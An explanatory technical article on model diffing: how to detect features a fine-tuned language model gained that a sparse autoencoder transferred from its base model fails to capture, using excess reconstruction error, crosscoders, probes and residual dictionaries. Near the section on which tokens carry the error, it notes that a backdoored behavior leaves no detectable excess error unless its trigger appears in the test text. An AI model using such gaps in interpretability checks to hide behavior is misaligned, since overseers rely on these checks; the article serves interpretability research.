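# Detecting the features of a fine-tuned model that a transferred sparse dictionary misses

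## How a dictionary moved to another model can miss features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a language model. It approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of those directions are active on something a person can name, such as base64 text or a chemical element. Training a good SAE takes a lot of compute, so people often take one trained on one model (the source model) and apply it to a fine-tuned version of that model (the target model). Fine-tuning may have added features that the old dictionary lacks. Finding them is part of model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a model. Some missing features show up in the part of the target model's state that the old dictionary fails to reconstruct, but others leave no trace there.

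### Activations and dictionaries

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step Attn moves information between tokens, the MLP step works on each token separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention adds its output. Each layer only adds to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, written $x$ below.

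SAEs assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, and that it fits in more such directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap a little. Barez and colleagues treat both assumptions as working hypotheses and list counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a single direction.

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

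$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix, normally of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction at this token. A dictionary entry, with its strength and direction, is a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for the concept in the model. The distinction is useful here because the question is which features have no latent.

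The function $\sigma$ makes every strength nonnegative and sets most of them to exactly zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any strength below it. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each token. BatchTopK applies that rule across a whole batch, so each token uses $k$ latents only on average, and a difficult token can use more than an easy one. The choice of $\sigma$ determines where a missing feature shows up.

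### Scoring a reconstruction

Explained variance (EV) is the share of the variance of activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the dataset. A dictionary that always output the average would score zero. The average number of latents active per token is L0. An EV figure means little without the L0 beside it, because an SAE that uses more latents per token can nearly always reconstruct better.

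A third measure concerns the effect on the model. The analyst splices the SAE into the network, so that $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ and the later layers run on the replacement, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turns this into a percentage, the loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)}{CE(0) - CE(x)},$$

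where $CE$ is the average prediction loss with the bracketed vector in place. A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. The scale flatters. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, zeros push it to 10.0, and the SAE gives 2.4. The loss recovered is 95%, although the model's loss has risen by a fifth. Lieberum and colleagues use the plain increase as their primary metric instead.

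None of these figures is enough to show that the latents are good. *SAEBench* (2025) describes the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tested SAEs on synthetic data, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor latents, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor explained variance.

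### Why people reuse dictionaries

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into a chat assistant through post-training, which is further training on conversations, instructions and human preferences. Afterward, other people fine-tune the assistant for their own purposes, sometimes on one narrow task. Each step produces a new model, which in principle needs its own SAEs.

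Few groups have enough compute to train a new dictionary for every model. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, which took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For the next generation of models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. Even with those resources, the team reused the base-model SAEs for the chat models, training copies of them further on the chat models' own responses (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Groups with less compute tend to skip this further training and apply the base dictionary unchanged, which often works tolerably by the measures above.

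### What a new feature does to the error

Write the target model's activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + e,$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. A toy case with three dimensions and two latents is enough to show how a feature can end up in $e$ or stay out of it.

Let the latents have directions $d_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1,0)$, and let the encoder copy the first two coordinates, setting negative values to zero. On the source model, latent 1 fires on French text and latent 2 on requests for help. Someone then fine-tunes the model to refuse certain requests.

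Suppose training creates a refusal feature along the third axis. On a French sentence that the model is about to refuse, the activation is $(3,0,2)$. The SAE returns $(3,0,0)$, leaving the error $e = (0,0,2)$. The error preserves the new feature's full strength and direction, so anyone who studies $e$ will find it.

Training could also make the model write along the second axis whenever it is about to refuse, on text where the source model wrote nothing there. The activation is then $(3,2,0)$, which the SAE reconstructs exactly, so $e$ is zero even though the model now uses the direction for something new. An analyst who trusts the old label will misread the latent as "request for help".

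A new feature might also lie along the diagonal, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that no latent has. At strength 2 it gives the activation $(1.41, 1.41, 0)$. Both old latents fire at 1.41 and their sum matches the activation exactly, so $e$ is again zero. The analyst reports French text together with a request for help. The only sign of the new feature is that two latents fire (an L0 of two) at a token where a single latent along the diagonal would have been enough.

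A change in a feature's strength can also put it in the error. If fine-tuning makes the French feature three times as strong, the SAE reconstructs the activation $(9,0,0)$ perfectly. If fine-tuning weakens the feature to 0.8 and the SAE has a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the latent does not fire and the whole 0.8 ends up in $e$, even though there is no new direction. A new feature along $(0,-1,0)$ lies in the same plane as the two latents, but it goes entirely into the error because latent strengths cannot be negative. A feature stays out of the error only if a non-negative combination of latents can produce it, so lying in the subspace they span is not enough.

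The diagonal case has a counterpart in real SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same model, GPT-2 Small. Latents whose cosine similarity to every existing latent was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had lacked that information. Latents that resembled existing ones tended to make it worse, because the dictionary now counted the same information twice. Some of these resembled several old latents at once. As a hypothetical example, the paper describes a "blue square" latent that a small SAE would express as "blue" plus "square". It also decomposes a real "Einstein" latent into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". Both SAEs in each comparison read the same activations, so composite latents can appear without any fine-tuning.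 Neither a composite latent in a freshly trained dictionary nor a zero error is therefore strong evidence about whether fine-tuning created anything.

### More directions than dimensions

The toy dictionary has fewer latents than dimensions, whereas real ones have many more. The Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, have between 16,000 and a million latents for activations with a few thousand dimensions. As long as the latents' directions surround the origin, some non-negative combination of them reproduces any vector exactly. So a real dictionary doesn't miss a direction entirely, as the toy one missed the third axis, but some directions take more latents to reproduce than others.

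If a dictionary contains all three axes, three latents can perfectly reconstruct a new feature along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$. If the SAE may use only two, a third of the feature's squared length stays in the error, and with one latent two thirds stay. The error can be much larger in high dimensions. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,000 dimensions, the closest to a new random direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so the best single latent recovers less than 1% of its squared length. Trained dictionaries are not random, and a feature that fine-tuning builds from existing features may be close to a combination of a few latents. A feature unrelated to anything in the dictionary takes many latents to reconstruct, so most of it will probably stay in $e$.

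Which of these happens also depends on the sparsity rule. A JumpReLU encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by thresholds, so any latent whose encoder weights overlap enough with the new direction will fire. L0 rises, those latents absorb part of the feature, and the error grows less than it otherwise would. Under TopK, the number of active latents is fixed at every token, so the new direction either displaces latents that would have encoded something else or goes unreconstructed. The error rises in both cases. Barez and colleagues describe BatchTopK as applying its batch budget in training and switching to a single global threshold at inference. L0 can therefore change when a BatchTopK dictionary is moved to another model, unless the analyst imposes the budget again. Reporting EV alone can miss this, because EV can stay the same on the target model while every token uses ten more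 latents than before.

Fine-tuning can change an SAE's latent strengths a lot while barely changing the model's raw activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) followed models through four fine-tuning tasks and found that the raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with their starting point throughout, while the similarity for the latent strengths fell as low as 0.557. Some of that fall may be trivial, since a tiny shift can push a latent across its threshold. Still, a measure based only on vector distance would have shown almost no change.

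The spliced loss can be even less sensitive than EV to features the dictionary misses. Lieberum and colleagues ran base-model SAEs on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and transfer looked better by this loss than by unexplained variance. They guess that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. The new features would then lower EV but barely change the loss. This guess fits both measurements, and if it is right, the loss is a poor way to detect those features.

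### Kinds of miss and the tools for them

A rise in reconstruction error can indicate only one kind of miss, a new direction that the old latents cannot reconstruct within their sparsity budget. Even then, the rise is ambiguous because factors unrelated to new features also raise the error.

A transferred dictionary can miss features because the text is unfamiliar to it. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on subsets of a public text collection, with the model unchanged, and got the worst result on Europarl, a multilingual set. They attributed this to training data that was mostly English. Chat transcripts are similarly unfamiliar to an SAE trained only on web pages, whichever model produces the activations.

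The other is ordinary SAE imperfection. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error that SAEs leave on the models they were trained on. A linear map from the activation could predict about half of the error vector, and large SAEs had high error on largely the same tokens as small ones. They attribute part of the error to features that the dictionary has not learned, and they split the rest into a linear and a nonlinear remainder. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part were worse and less interpretable. All of this error is present in $e$ before any fine-tuning.

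A single score on the target model mixes these causes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a base-model SAE to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and measured an EV of 0.50 on 549 items that the model had refused or got wrong. That could reflect new features, odd text, a mediocre SAE or some of each. An analyst can only start to separate these causes by running the same dictionary on the source model with the same text. The excess error is the error that appears on the target model but not on the source model.

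| Kind of miss | Where it shows | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | Excess error, higher L0, or both | Residual dictionary; crosscoder; difference dictionary |
| Old direction reused | The old latent fires on different text; error can stay flat | Comparison of each latent's firing in both models on the same text; difference dictionary |
| Old direction rescaled | The latent's strength; error if it drops below threshold | Latent Scaling |
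| Unfamiliar text | Error on both models | Source-model run on the same text; residual dictionary for that domain |
| Ordinary SAE imperfection | Error on both models, on familiar text too | Subtraction of the source model's error; a better SAE |

A residual dictionary is a small second SAE trained to reconstruct the error $e$ of the frozen first one. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposed it for specialised text on an unchanged language model, so the paper's results apply to unfamiliar text, and using the method on a fine-tuned model is an extension. The second SAE can only recover features that contribute to $e$, so in the toy example it would find the third-axis feature and miss the diagonal one.

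A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the full activations of both models at once, so it can learn features that a transferred dictionary misses. The candidates are its exclusive latents, whose decoder direction is near zero in one of the two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and easily lost among everything the two models share. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained, so candidates need checking. One check, Latent Scaling, uses least squares to fit how much a latent explains in each model's activations. This separates a direction that the source model lacks from one that it uses at a different strength.

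A difference dictionary (diff-SAE) takes as its input the target activation minus the source activation at the same token. The old dictionary can't replace it. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) passed the change made by LoRA adapters, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, through base-model SAEs and got reconstruction errors larger than the change itself at every layer. This doesn't prove that the adapters wrote in new directions, because those SAEs had never trained on difference vectors. In the toy example, the difference is nonzero for the third-axis feature, the reused axis, the diagonal and the rescaled French feature, so a difference dictionary could pick up all four. The analyst would still have to separate the new directions from the old.

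## Measuring the extra reconstruction error on the target model

Before training a residual dictionary, a crosscoder or a difference dictionary, an analyst can measure how much worse the old dictionary reconstructs the target model's activations than the original model's. This takes little more than running both models over the same text. It gives the size of the extra error, the tokens where it occurs, and some indication of whether another dictionary could learn anything from it. It misses features like the reused axis and the diagonal in the toy example, because they leave no error.

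### Running both models on the same text

The analyst needs two collections of text. One resembles the dictionary's training data, which usually means web pages. The other resembles the material of post-training, which usually means conversations. The procedure is then:

1. Tokenize each document once and feed identical tokens to the source model and the target model. Every token now has two activations from the same layer, one per model.
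2. Pass both activations through the frozen source dictionary, with the thresholds and input scaling it had in training.
3. Record the squared error and the number of active latents at each token, separately for each model.
4. Pass the target model's activations through a native dictionary as well, meaning one of the same width and L0 that someone trained on the target model itself. Its score is a rough ceiling on what the old dictionary could have achieved.
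5. Compute the unexplained share $U$ (one minus EV) for each combination of dictionary, model and text.

Conversations with responses that the target model wrote are probably better than conversations from a dataset for finding what post-training added. When the target model processes a refusal from a dataset, it may not be in the state in which it would refuse. Its own responses avoid this problem, although the source model then has to process text it would not have produced.

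Each document should also go through the models separately. SAE training pipelines often pack several documents into one long block, so a token can attend to the end of an unrelated document. This changes the token's activation for reasons other than fine-tuning.

### Subtracting the effects of text and drift

Suppose the measurements come out as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Unexplained share | Web text | Chat text |
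|---|---|---|
| Source dictionary on source model | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Source dictionary on target model | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Native dictionary on target model | not needed | 0.34 |

An analyst who ran only the target model would see the unexplained share climb from 0.29 on web text to 0.47 on chat, and might blame fine-tuning for the whole 0.18. But the source model's share also climbs, by 0.07, because conversations are unfamiliar to a dictionary trained on web pages. Excess error is therefore a difference of differences, over model and over text:

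$$\Delta = \big(U_T^{\text{chat}} - U_S^{\text{chat}}\big) - \big(U_T^{\text{web}} - U_S^{\text{web}}\big) = (0.47-0.35)-(0.29-0.28) = 0.11.$$

The first bracket compares the two models on the same text. The second removes the part of the difference that also appears on ordinary text, such as a slight drift in all the activations.

Subtracting the second bracket can hide a feature that fine-tuning created if that feature is active on every kind of text, because the error it adds to both brackets cancels out. The analyst should therefore report the plain chat difference of 0.12 next to the 0.11, and look into the web difference if it is more than 0.01 or 0.02.

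The native dictionary leaves 0.34 unexplained, 0.13 less than the old dictionary on the same activations, which indicates how much of the error is recoverable. The target model's chat activations have therefore not become much harder to compress, and the old dictionary fits them badly. If the native dictionary had left 0.46 unexplained, another dictionary of that size could have removed almost none of the error, however large the excess error was.

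Comparing the old dictionary with the ceiling is unfair if the native dictionary was trained on conversations, because part of the native dictionary's advantage then comes from familiar text. One check is to train another dictionary on the source model's chat activations. If its error were 0.27 where the web-trained dictionary's is 0.35, familiarity would account for 0.08 of the 0.13 advantage, leaving only about 0.05 for fine-tuning to explain. Training the native dictionary on web text instead would remove the effect of familiarity, but that dictionary might then lack chat features too.

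Three accounting details can move these numbers by as much as the effect itself.

- **Sparsity.** Extra active latents on the target model would hide part of the excess, so the analyst should either impose the same L0 on both models or report both figures.
- **The denominator.** If fine-tuning shrinks the variance of the activations from 100 to 75 while the squared error stays at 28, the unexplained share rises from 0.28 to 0.37, although the dictionary does exactly as well as before. Dividing both models' errors by the source model's variance guards against this.
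- **Sampling noise.** Neighboring tokens share most of their context, so a million tokens from 500 conversations carry far less information than a million independent ones. An interval for the excess should come from resampling whole conversations.

### What happened when researchers moved dictionaries

In 2024, researchers ran an early version of this test on three pairs of base and chat models. They trained one SAE on each model in a pair, at the same middle layer and on the same public text collection, and then swapped the SAEs. On Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE achieved nearly as good a spliced loss in the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, though it needed more active latents per token.

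The transferred SAEs failed on activations with unusually large norms. These made up less than 1% of tokens in every model (about 0.2% in Mistral), but they ruined the averages, so the researchers had to leave them out of most of their scores. Most came from the token that marks the start of a text, and in the Mistral models many others came from newlines. On Gemma v1 2B the SAEs did not transfer at all, even without these outliers. The chat version's weights had moved unusually far from the base version's, which probably explains the failure.

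They also found that training Mistral's base SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations made it about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it no longer needed the outliers removed. Most of the error therefore came from a small misfit that a short training run could fix. This doesn't show that the repaired SAE had learned the chat model's new features. The 5 million tokens came from the same general text collection, with no conversations chosen to bring out chat behavior, and the researchers did not check whether the repaired latents were as interpretable.

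A similar pattern appeared in models fine-tuned for one skill. The activations of a mathematics version of Mistral-7B had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's, and the base SAE still performed well. For a Python version of Gemma 2B, which had already been through chat training, the average was 0.67, and the SAE's scores collapsed. Comparing activations is a quick way to predict failures this large, but it is a poor guide to smaller changes in how strongly latents activate.

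All the swaps between base and chat models used a middle layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned models, then inserted both into the instruction-tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the native one, including on the model's own responses to instructions.

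Wang and colleagues conclude that the base SAE misses directions that matter for following instructions. That is plausible, but the gap they describe is in the loss, and it could also come from old features that fine-tuning made stronger. Close to the output, a modest error in a familiar direction can change the next-token prediction a lot. Their EV also divides by the average squared length of the activations instead of the variance around the mean, which makes scores look higher. With a variance of 100, a squared mean of 300 and an error of 28, their EV is 0.93 and the centered EV is 0.72. For other models, the useful advice is to measure several layers, including a late one, before concluding that a dictionary transfers.

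**Refitting.** In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of latents on four base models of about a billion parameters each, froze it, and attached Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The chat model's EV was 1.006 times that of its own dedicated SAE, so by this measure the base models' latents appear to transfer fully.

Attaching a model means training a new encoder and decoder for it, so every latent gets a new direction in that model. Only the original four models' choice of which latents should fire on a given text stays frozen. The new decoder could therefore represent a direction created by post-training under an old latent's label, without leaving any error. The result supports reusing the labels, but it is weak evidence that the old directions are enough. When Ognev and colleagues attached a held-out Gemma model by training a decoder alone, it reached only 0.795 of a dedicated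 SAE's score, against 0.984 with the full refit. A fine-tuned model is much closer to its source than Gemma is to the other three, so its score would probably drop less.

They trained on English educational web pages and tested only one chat model, and they say this does not establish the general case. A ratio above one also shows that a dedicated SAE is not a true upper bound, since it comes from one training run with a finite budget.

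### How much the dictionary's training text matters

In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept each model fixed and varied the text used to train its SAEs. They trained SAEs on seven chat and instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families in three ways: on web text packed into blocks of 2,048 tokens, on conversations packed into blocks of the same size, and on whole conversations processed one at a time. They then scored the SAEs on 5,000 other conversations, with a separate score for the template tokens, which are the special markers that open and close each speaker's turn.

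For one SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the log₂ squared error on template tokens was 5.20 after training on web text, 1.51 after training on packed conversations and 0.65 after training on whole conversations. Training on web text left about 23 times as much error as training on whole conversations. Switching from web text to packed conversations reduced the error by a factor of 13, and keeping the conversations whole reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

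Averaging over all tokens hides most of the error at template tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues compared packed conversations with whole ones at the same maximum length. Keeping conversations whole cut the average error by a factor of about 1.5 and the template-token error by a factor of about 6, but the error at a template token was still about five times the average.

None of this error is evidence of new features, because the model never changed. A dictionary trained on web text will reconstruct template tokens poorly in any chat model. Subtracting the source model's error on the same text is supposed to remove this effect, but it works poorly here. A base model has had little or no training on the template markers, so its activations on them are strange and its error is an arbitrary baseline. An analyst can compute the excess error with and without template tokens, and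 repeat the test with the markers replaced by ordinary words such as "User" and "Assistant". If the excess disappears along with the markers, the fine-tuned model may have learned little more than a new format.

Subject matter can be as important as format. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on the unchanged Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs at every sparsity level they compared. They put every example into the same format, so some of the gain may come from unusually regular text. Still, the gain is larger than the excess of 0.11 in the invented example, and no fine-tuning was involved. Someone who compares an old web-trained dictionary with a new chat-trained one and attributes the gap to fine-tuning could therefore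 be entirely wrong about the cause.

### Which tokens carry the error

An excess error of 0.11 could be spread over all the tokens or come from a handful. Because both models read the same tokens, the analyst can subtract the squared error on the source from the squared error on the target at each token, then sort the tokens by the difference.

Outliers come first because they can cause extra error by themselves. Suppose 0.2% of tokens have activations ten times the usual length, so they make up about 17% of the total squared length. Say the dictionary leaves 0.30 of the squared length of ordinary tokens unexplained on both models. If it reconstructs the outliers perfectly on the source model, where they were in its training data, the overall unexplained share is 0.25. If it fails on them completely on the target model, the share is 0.42. The extra error is then 0.17, even though the target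 model has no new features.

Subtracting the web-text difference would cancel this only if outliers were equally common in both collections, and they probably aren't. Every document has one start-of-text token, so short conversations contain more of them per thousand tokens than long web pages do. It is safest to report the excess with outliers removed, along with the share of tokens removed and the rule for removing them.

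SAEs also reconstruct early tokens more easily, so Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of every text from their analysis. This works for long web documents but not for conversations, because many prompts are shorter than 200 tokens and a refusal often starts in the first few words of the response. Comparing tokens at similar positions in the two collections accounts for position without discarding these tokens.

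After these checks, the analyst can group the remaining excess by prompt and by behavior. The analyst can first rank the prompts by their average token-level excess. If the top fifty are mostly requests for dangerous information, the excess may be related to the topic or to the model's decision to refuse. To tell which, the analyst can compare requests on that topic that the target model refused with ones it answered. If the excess appears only where the model refused, it is more likely to involve the refusal.

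The grouping is necessary because a large effect on rare tokens may hardly change the average over all tokens. If a behavior involves one token in a thousand, and the unexplained share on those tokens rises from 0.35 to 0.85, the average over all tokens rises only from 0.35 to 0.3505. When Ognev and colleagues trained the same dictionary from three different random seeds, the EV scores for each model agreed to within 0.003, which is six times the size of this change. Anyone comparing the old dictionary's average with a native one's would therefore miss the behavior. Ognev and colleagues note about their own scores that averages over all tokens give too little weight to rare ones.

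So a small average excess is reassuring only about common features. For a rare behavior, the analyst needs text that contains many examples of it and a score computed on the relevant tokens. A backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, would be an extreme case because it adds no excess error if the trigger isn't in the text.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Once the analyst has located an excess, the next question is whether another dictionary could learn it. A useful test comes from Engels and colleagues, who fitted a matrix $b$ to predict the error vector from the activation:

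$$b^* = \arg\min_b\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b\,x - e\rVert^2, \qquad e_{\text{lin}} = b^*x, \qquad e_{\text{non}} = e - b^*x.$$

The toy example shows why this might separate missing features from other failures. The refusal feature on the third axis gave the activation $(3,0,2)$ and the error $(0,0,2)$. A matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts this error exactly on every input. With the weakened French feature and the threshold of 1, the latent does not fire at strength 0.8, so the error is $(0.8,0,0)$. At strength 3 it fires and the error is zero, and no matrix can predict both errors. Missing directions tend to leave linear error, while encoder mistakes on directions it already has tend to leave nonlinear error.

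Real error contains both, along with any part of the activation that doesn't break down into sparse features. Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial activations built from an SAE's output, so that they knew the true features. Noise added to the activations mostly turned up in their estimate of the dense part (a correlation of 0.98), and noise added to the reconstruction mostly turned up in the nonlinear part (0.90). When they built the activations from random vectors instead, the method did not behave as expected. The split is a reasonable guide for activations that resemble real ones, but it doesn't always hold.

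On real models, the matrix could predict between 15% and 72% of the error vector, depending on the layer and the SAE. The share fell as SAEs got wider and denser. These SAEs were tested on the models they were trained on, so a high share on the target model is not by itself a sign of fine-tuning. The analyst has to run the test on both models and compare the results.

In the invented example, suppose the source model's error of 0.35 on chat splits into 0.19 linear and 0.16 nonlinear, and the target's 0.47 into 0.29 linear and 0.18 nonlinear. Most of the increase (0.10 of 0.12) is linear, so an additional dictionary has a good chance of capturing it in latents. If the increase were mostly nonlinear, the more likely causes would be old features that now fall below their thresholds or fire at unfamiliar strengths, and adjusting the old dictionary would be more promising than adding to it.

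Gradient pursuit can help test for the second case. It is a search algorithm that looks for the best sparse combination of the existing decoder directions for each activation. Engels and colleagues used it in place of the SAE's encoder. With the same number of active latents, it reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They tested only unchanged models, but an analyst could run the same search on both the source and the target. If the search removes most of the excess error, the old directions were adequate and the old encoder was picking the wrong ones. Any excess that remains is more likely to reflect a missing direction.

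These tests do not establish that a learnable direction is new. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve for how the unexplained share falls with the number of latents $W$, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 latents active:

$$U(W) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

At 16,000 latents this gives about 0.31. Roughly 0.125 of that would disappear as the dictionary grew, 0.122 is nonlinear error, and the remaining 0.064 is linear error that would remain at any width. The last two figures depend on the trend continuing to much larger dictionaries than anyone had trained. If it does, about 40% of this dictionary's error consists of features that a wider dictionary would have learned on the source model before fine-tuning. A residual dictionary trained on the target model's error will learn many of these features.

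A second dictionary trained on the error would also find latents in the nonlinear part, which supposedly contains few missing features. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear error of a 16,000-latent dictionary and another on its nonlinear error, and the nonlinear one was only slightly worse. It left 59% of its input unexplained, against 54%, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Finding latents with a second dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the first one missed something important.

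Changing the text can produce the linear pattern without fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues ran the same tests on their medical SAEs and on Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs left a smaller error, and a matrix could predict less of it. They infer that the general-purpose SAEs missed medical features that would have been easy to learn. By the same reasoning, a dictionary trained on web text and applied to chat text should leave a good deal of linearly predictable error about chat topics in either model. Only the part of this error that is absent in the source model is relevant to fine-tuning.

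The matrix test is also insensitive to rare features because it fits all tokens together. A feature active on one token in a thousand barely affects the fit, so it can be perfectly linear and still add almost nothing to the linear share.

Predicting the size of the error is easier than predicting its direction, and may be more useful for finding unusual tokens. Across all their SAEs, Engels and colleagues could explain 70 to 95% of the variation in squared error length with a linear function of the activation. An analyst could fit this function on the source model's activations, apply it to the target's, and look at tokens where the actual error is much larger than predicted. Engels and colleagues did not try this across models, and a fine-tuned model's activations might make the prediction inaccurate for uninteresting reasons, so it would only help in choosing which tokens to read first.

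### Probing the error for a named behavior

An analyst who already has a behavior in mind can test for it more directly with a probe, a simple classifier (usually a logistic regression) that predicts a label from a vector. To look for refusal, the analyst labels each prompt by whether the target model refused it, takes the vectors at the start of the response, trains the probe on some prompts and tests it on others. The analyst uses the same labels to probe the target's reconstruction $\hat{x}_T$, the target's error $e_T$, and the source's error $e_S$ separately.

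| Probe on $\hat{x}_T$ | Probe on $e_T$ | Probe on $e_S$ | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Fails | The old latents already carry the behavior, perhaps in a reused direction |
| Weak | Works | Fails | The old dictionary misses something that fine-tuning added; the best case for a further dictionary |
| Weak | Works | Works | The old dictionary misses something that the source model also has, such as the harmfulness of the request |
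| Fails | Fails | Fails | The layer or position is wrong, or the behavior has no simple linear trace there |

The second row can be misleading, because SAEs tend to reconstruct activations with norms that are slightly too small. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions had norms about 10% smaller than the activations. In the toy case where the model reuses the second axis for refusal, the same shrinkage turns the activation $(3,2,0)$ into $(2.7,1.8,0)$ and leaves the error $(0.3,0.2,0)$. A probe on the error can then detect refusal from the second coordinate, even though the dictionary has a latent for that direction. The probe can do this nearly as well as it could from the original activation, because probes are not very sensitive to scale.

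The remedy is to fit a linear map from the reconstruction to the error, subtract its prediction, and probe the remainder, which contains no linear copy of the reconstruction. In the toy case the remainder is zero, so the probe correctly fails. Engels and colleagues checked that their linear error was more than this shrinkage. Its cosine with the activation was only about 0.5, whereas pure shrinkage would give a cosine near 1.

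Too little data can also make a probe seem to work when it doesn't. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred labeled prompts perfectly, even with random labels. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe works, and the test prompts should differ from them in topic as well as wording. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels gives the accuracy expected by chance.

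O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on web text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data did. A probe might well find refusal in a web-trained dictionary's error, but that wouldn't show that post-training created the feature. The source model may have had some version of it on text that the dictionary rarely saw. The probe on $e_S$ can test this only if the source model is run on the same prompts, and the test is limited by how well the base model handles conversation. A successful probe also doesn't show that the target model uses the information, and testing that requires intervening on the error.

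A probe can find a refusal direction that a further dictionary would miss. Because the probe is trained on labels, a few hundred examples of refusal may be enough. The dictionary is trained only to lower its total error. If refusal tokens make up a thousandth of the training text, a refusal latent reduces that error very little, and the dictionary may use the latent for something more common. After a positive probe, the analyst should therefore raise the share of refusals in the text before training the next dictionary. Otherwise, failing to find a refusal latent is only weak evidence that the model has no refusal feature.

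## Training a small dictionary on the leftover error

If the excess error looks learnable, the least compute-intensive way to find out what it contains is to keep the old dictionary unchanged and train a small one on whatever the old one fails to reconstruct. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues tested such a residual dictionary, which they call SAE Boost, in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They changed only the text and kept the language model fixed.

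### How SAE Boost works

The procedure starts from an SAE that someone has already trained on general text.

1. Freeze that SAE.
2. Run the language model on text from a new domain, pass every activation $x$ through the frozen SAE, and record the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Train a small SAE whose output $\hat{e}$ should match $e$.
4. At inference, run both SAEs and add their outputs, so that $x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$. With several domains, add the output of each domain's residual dictionary.

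The small SAE and its loss are

$$\hat{e} = W^{\mathrm{res}}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W^{\mathrm{res}}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b^{\mathrm{res}}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ penalizes dense latent activations.

The formula for $\hat{e}$ has no decoder bias, the constant vector that an ordinary SAE adds at every token. Koriagin and colleagues left it out so that when none of the new latents fire, the residual dictionary outputs exactly zero and the old reconstruction doesn't change.

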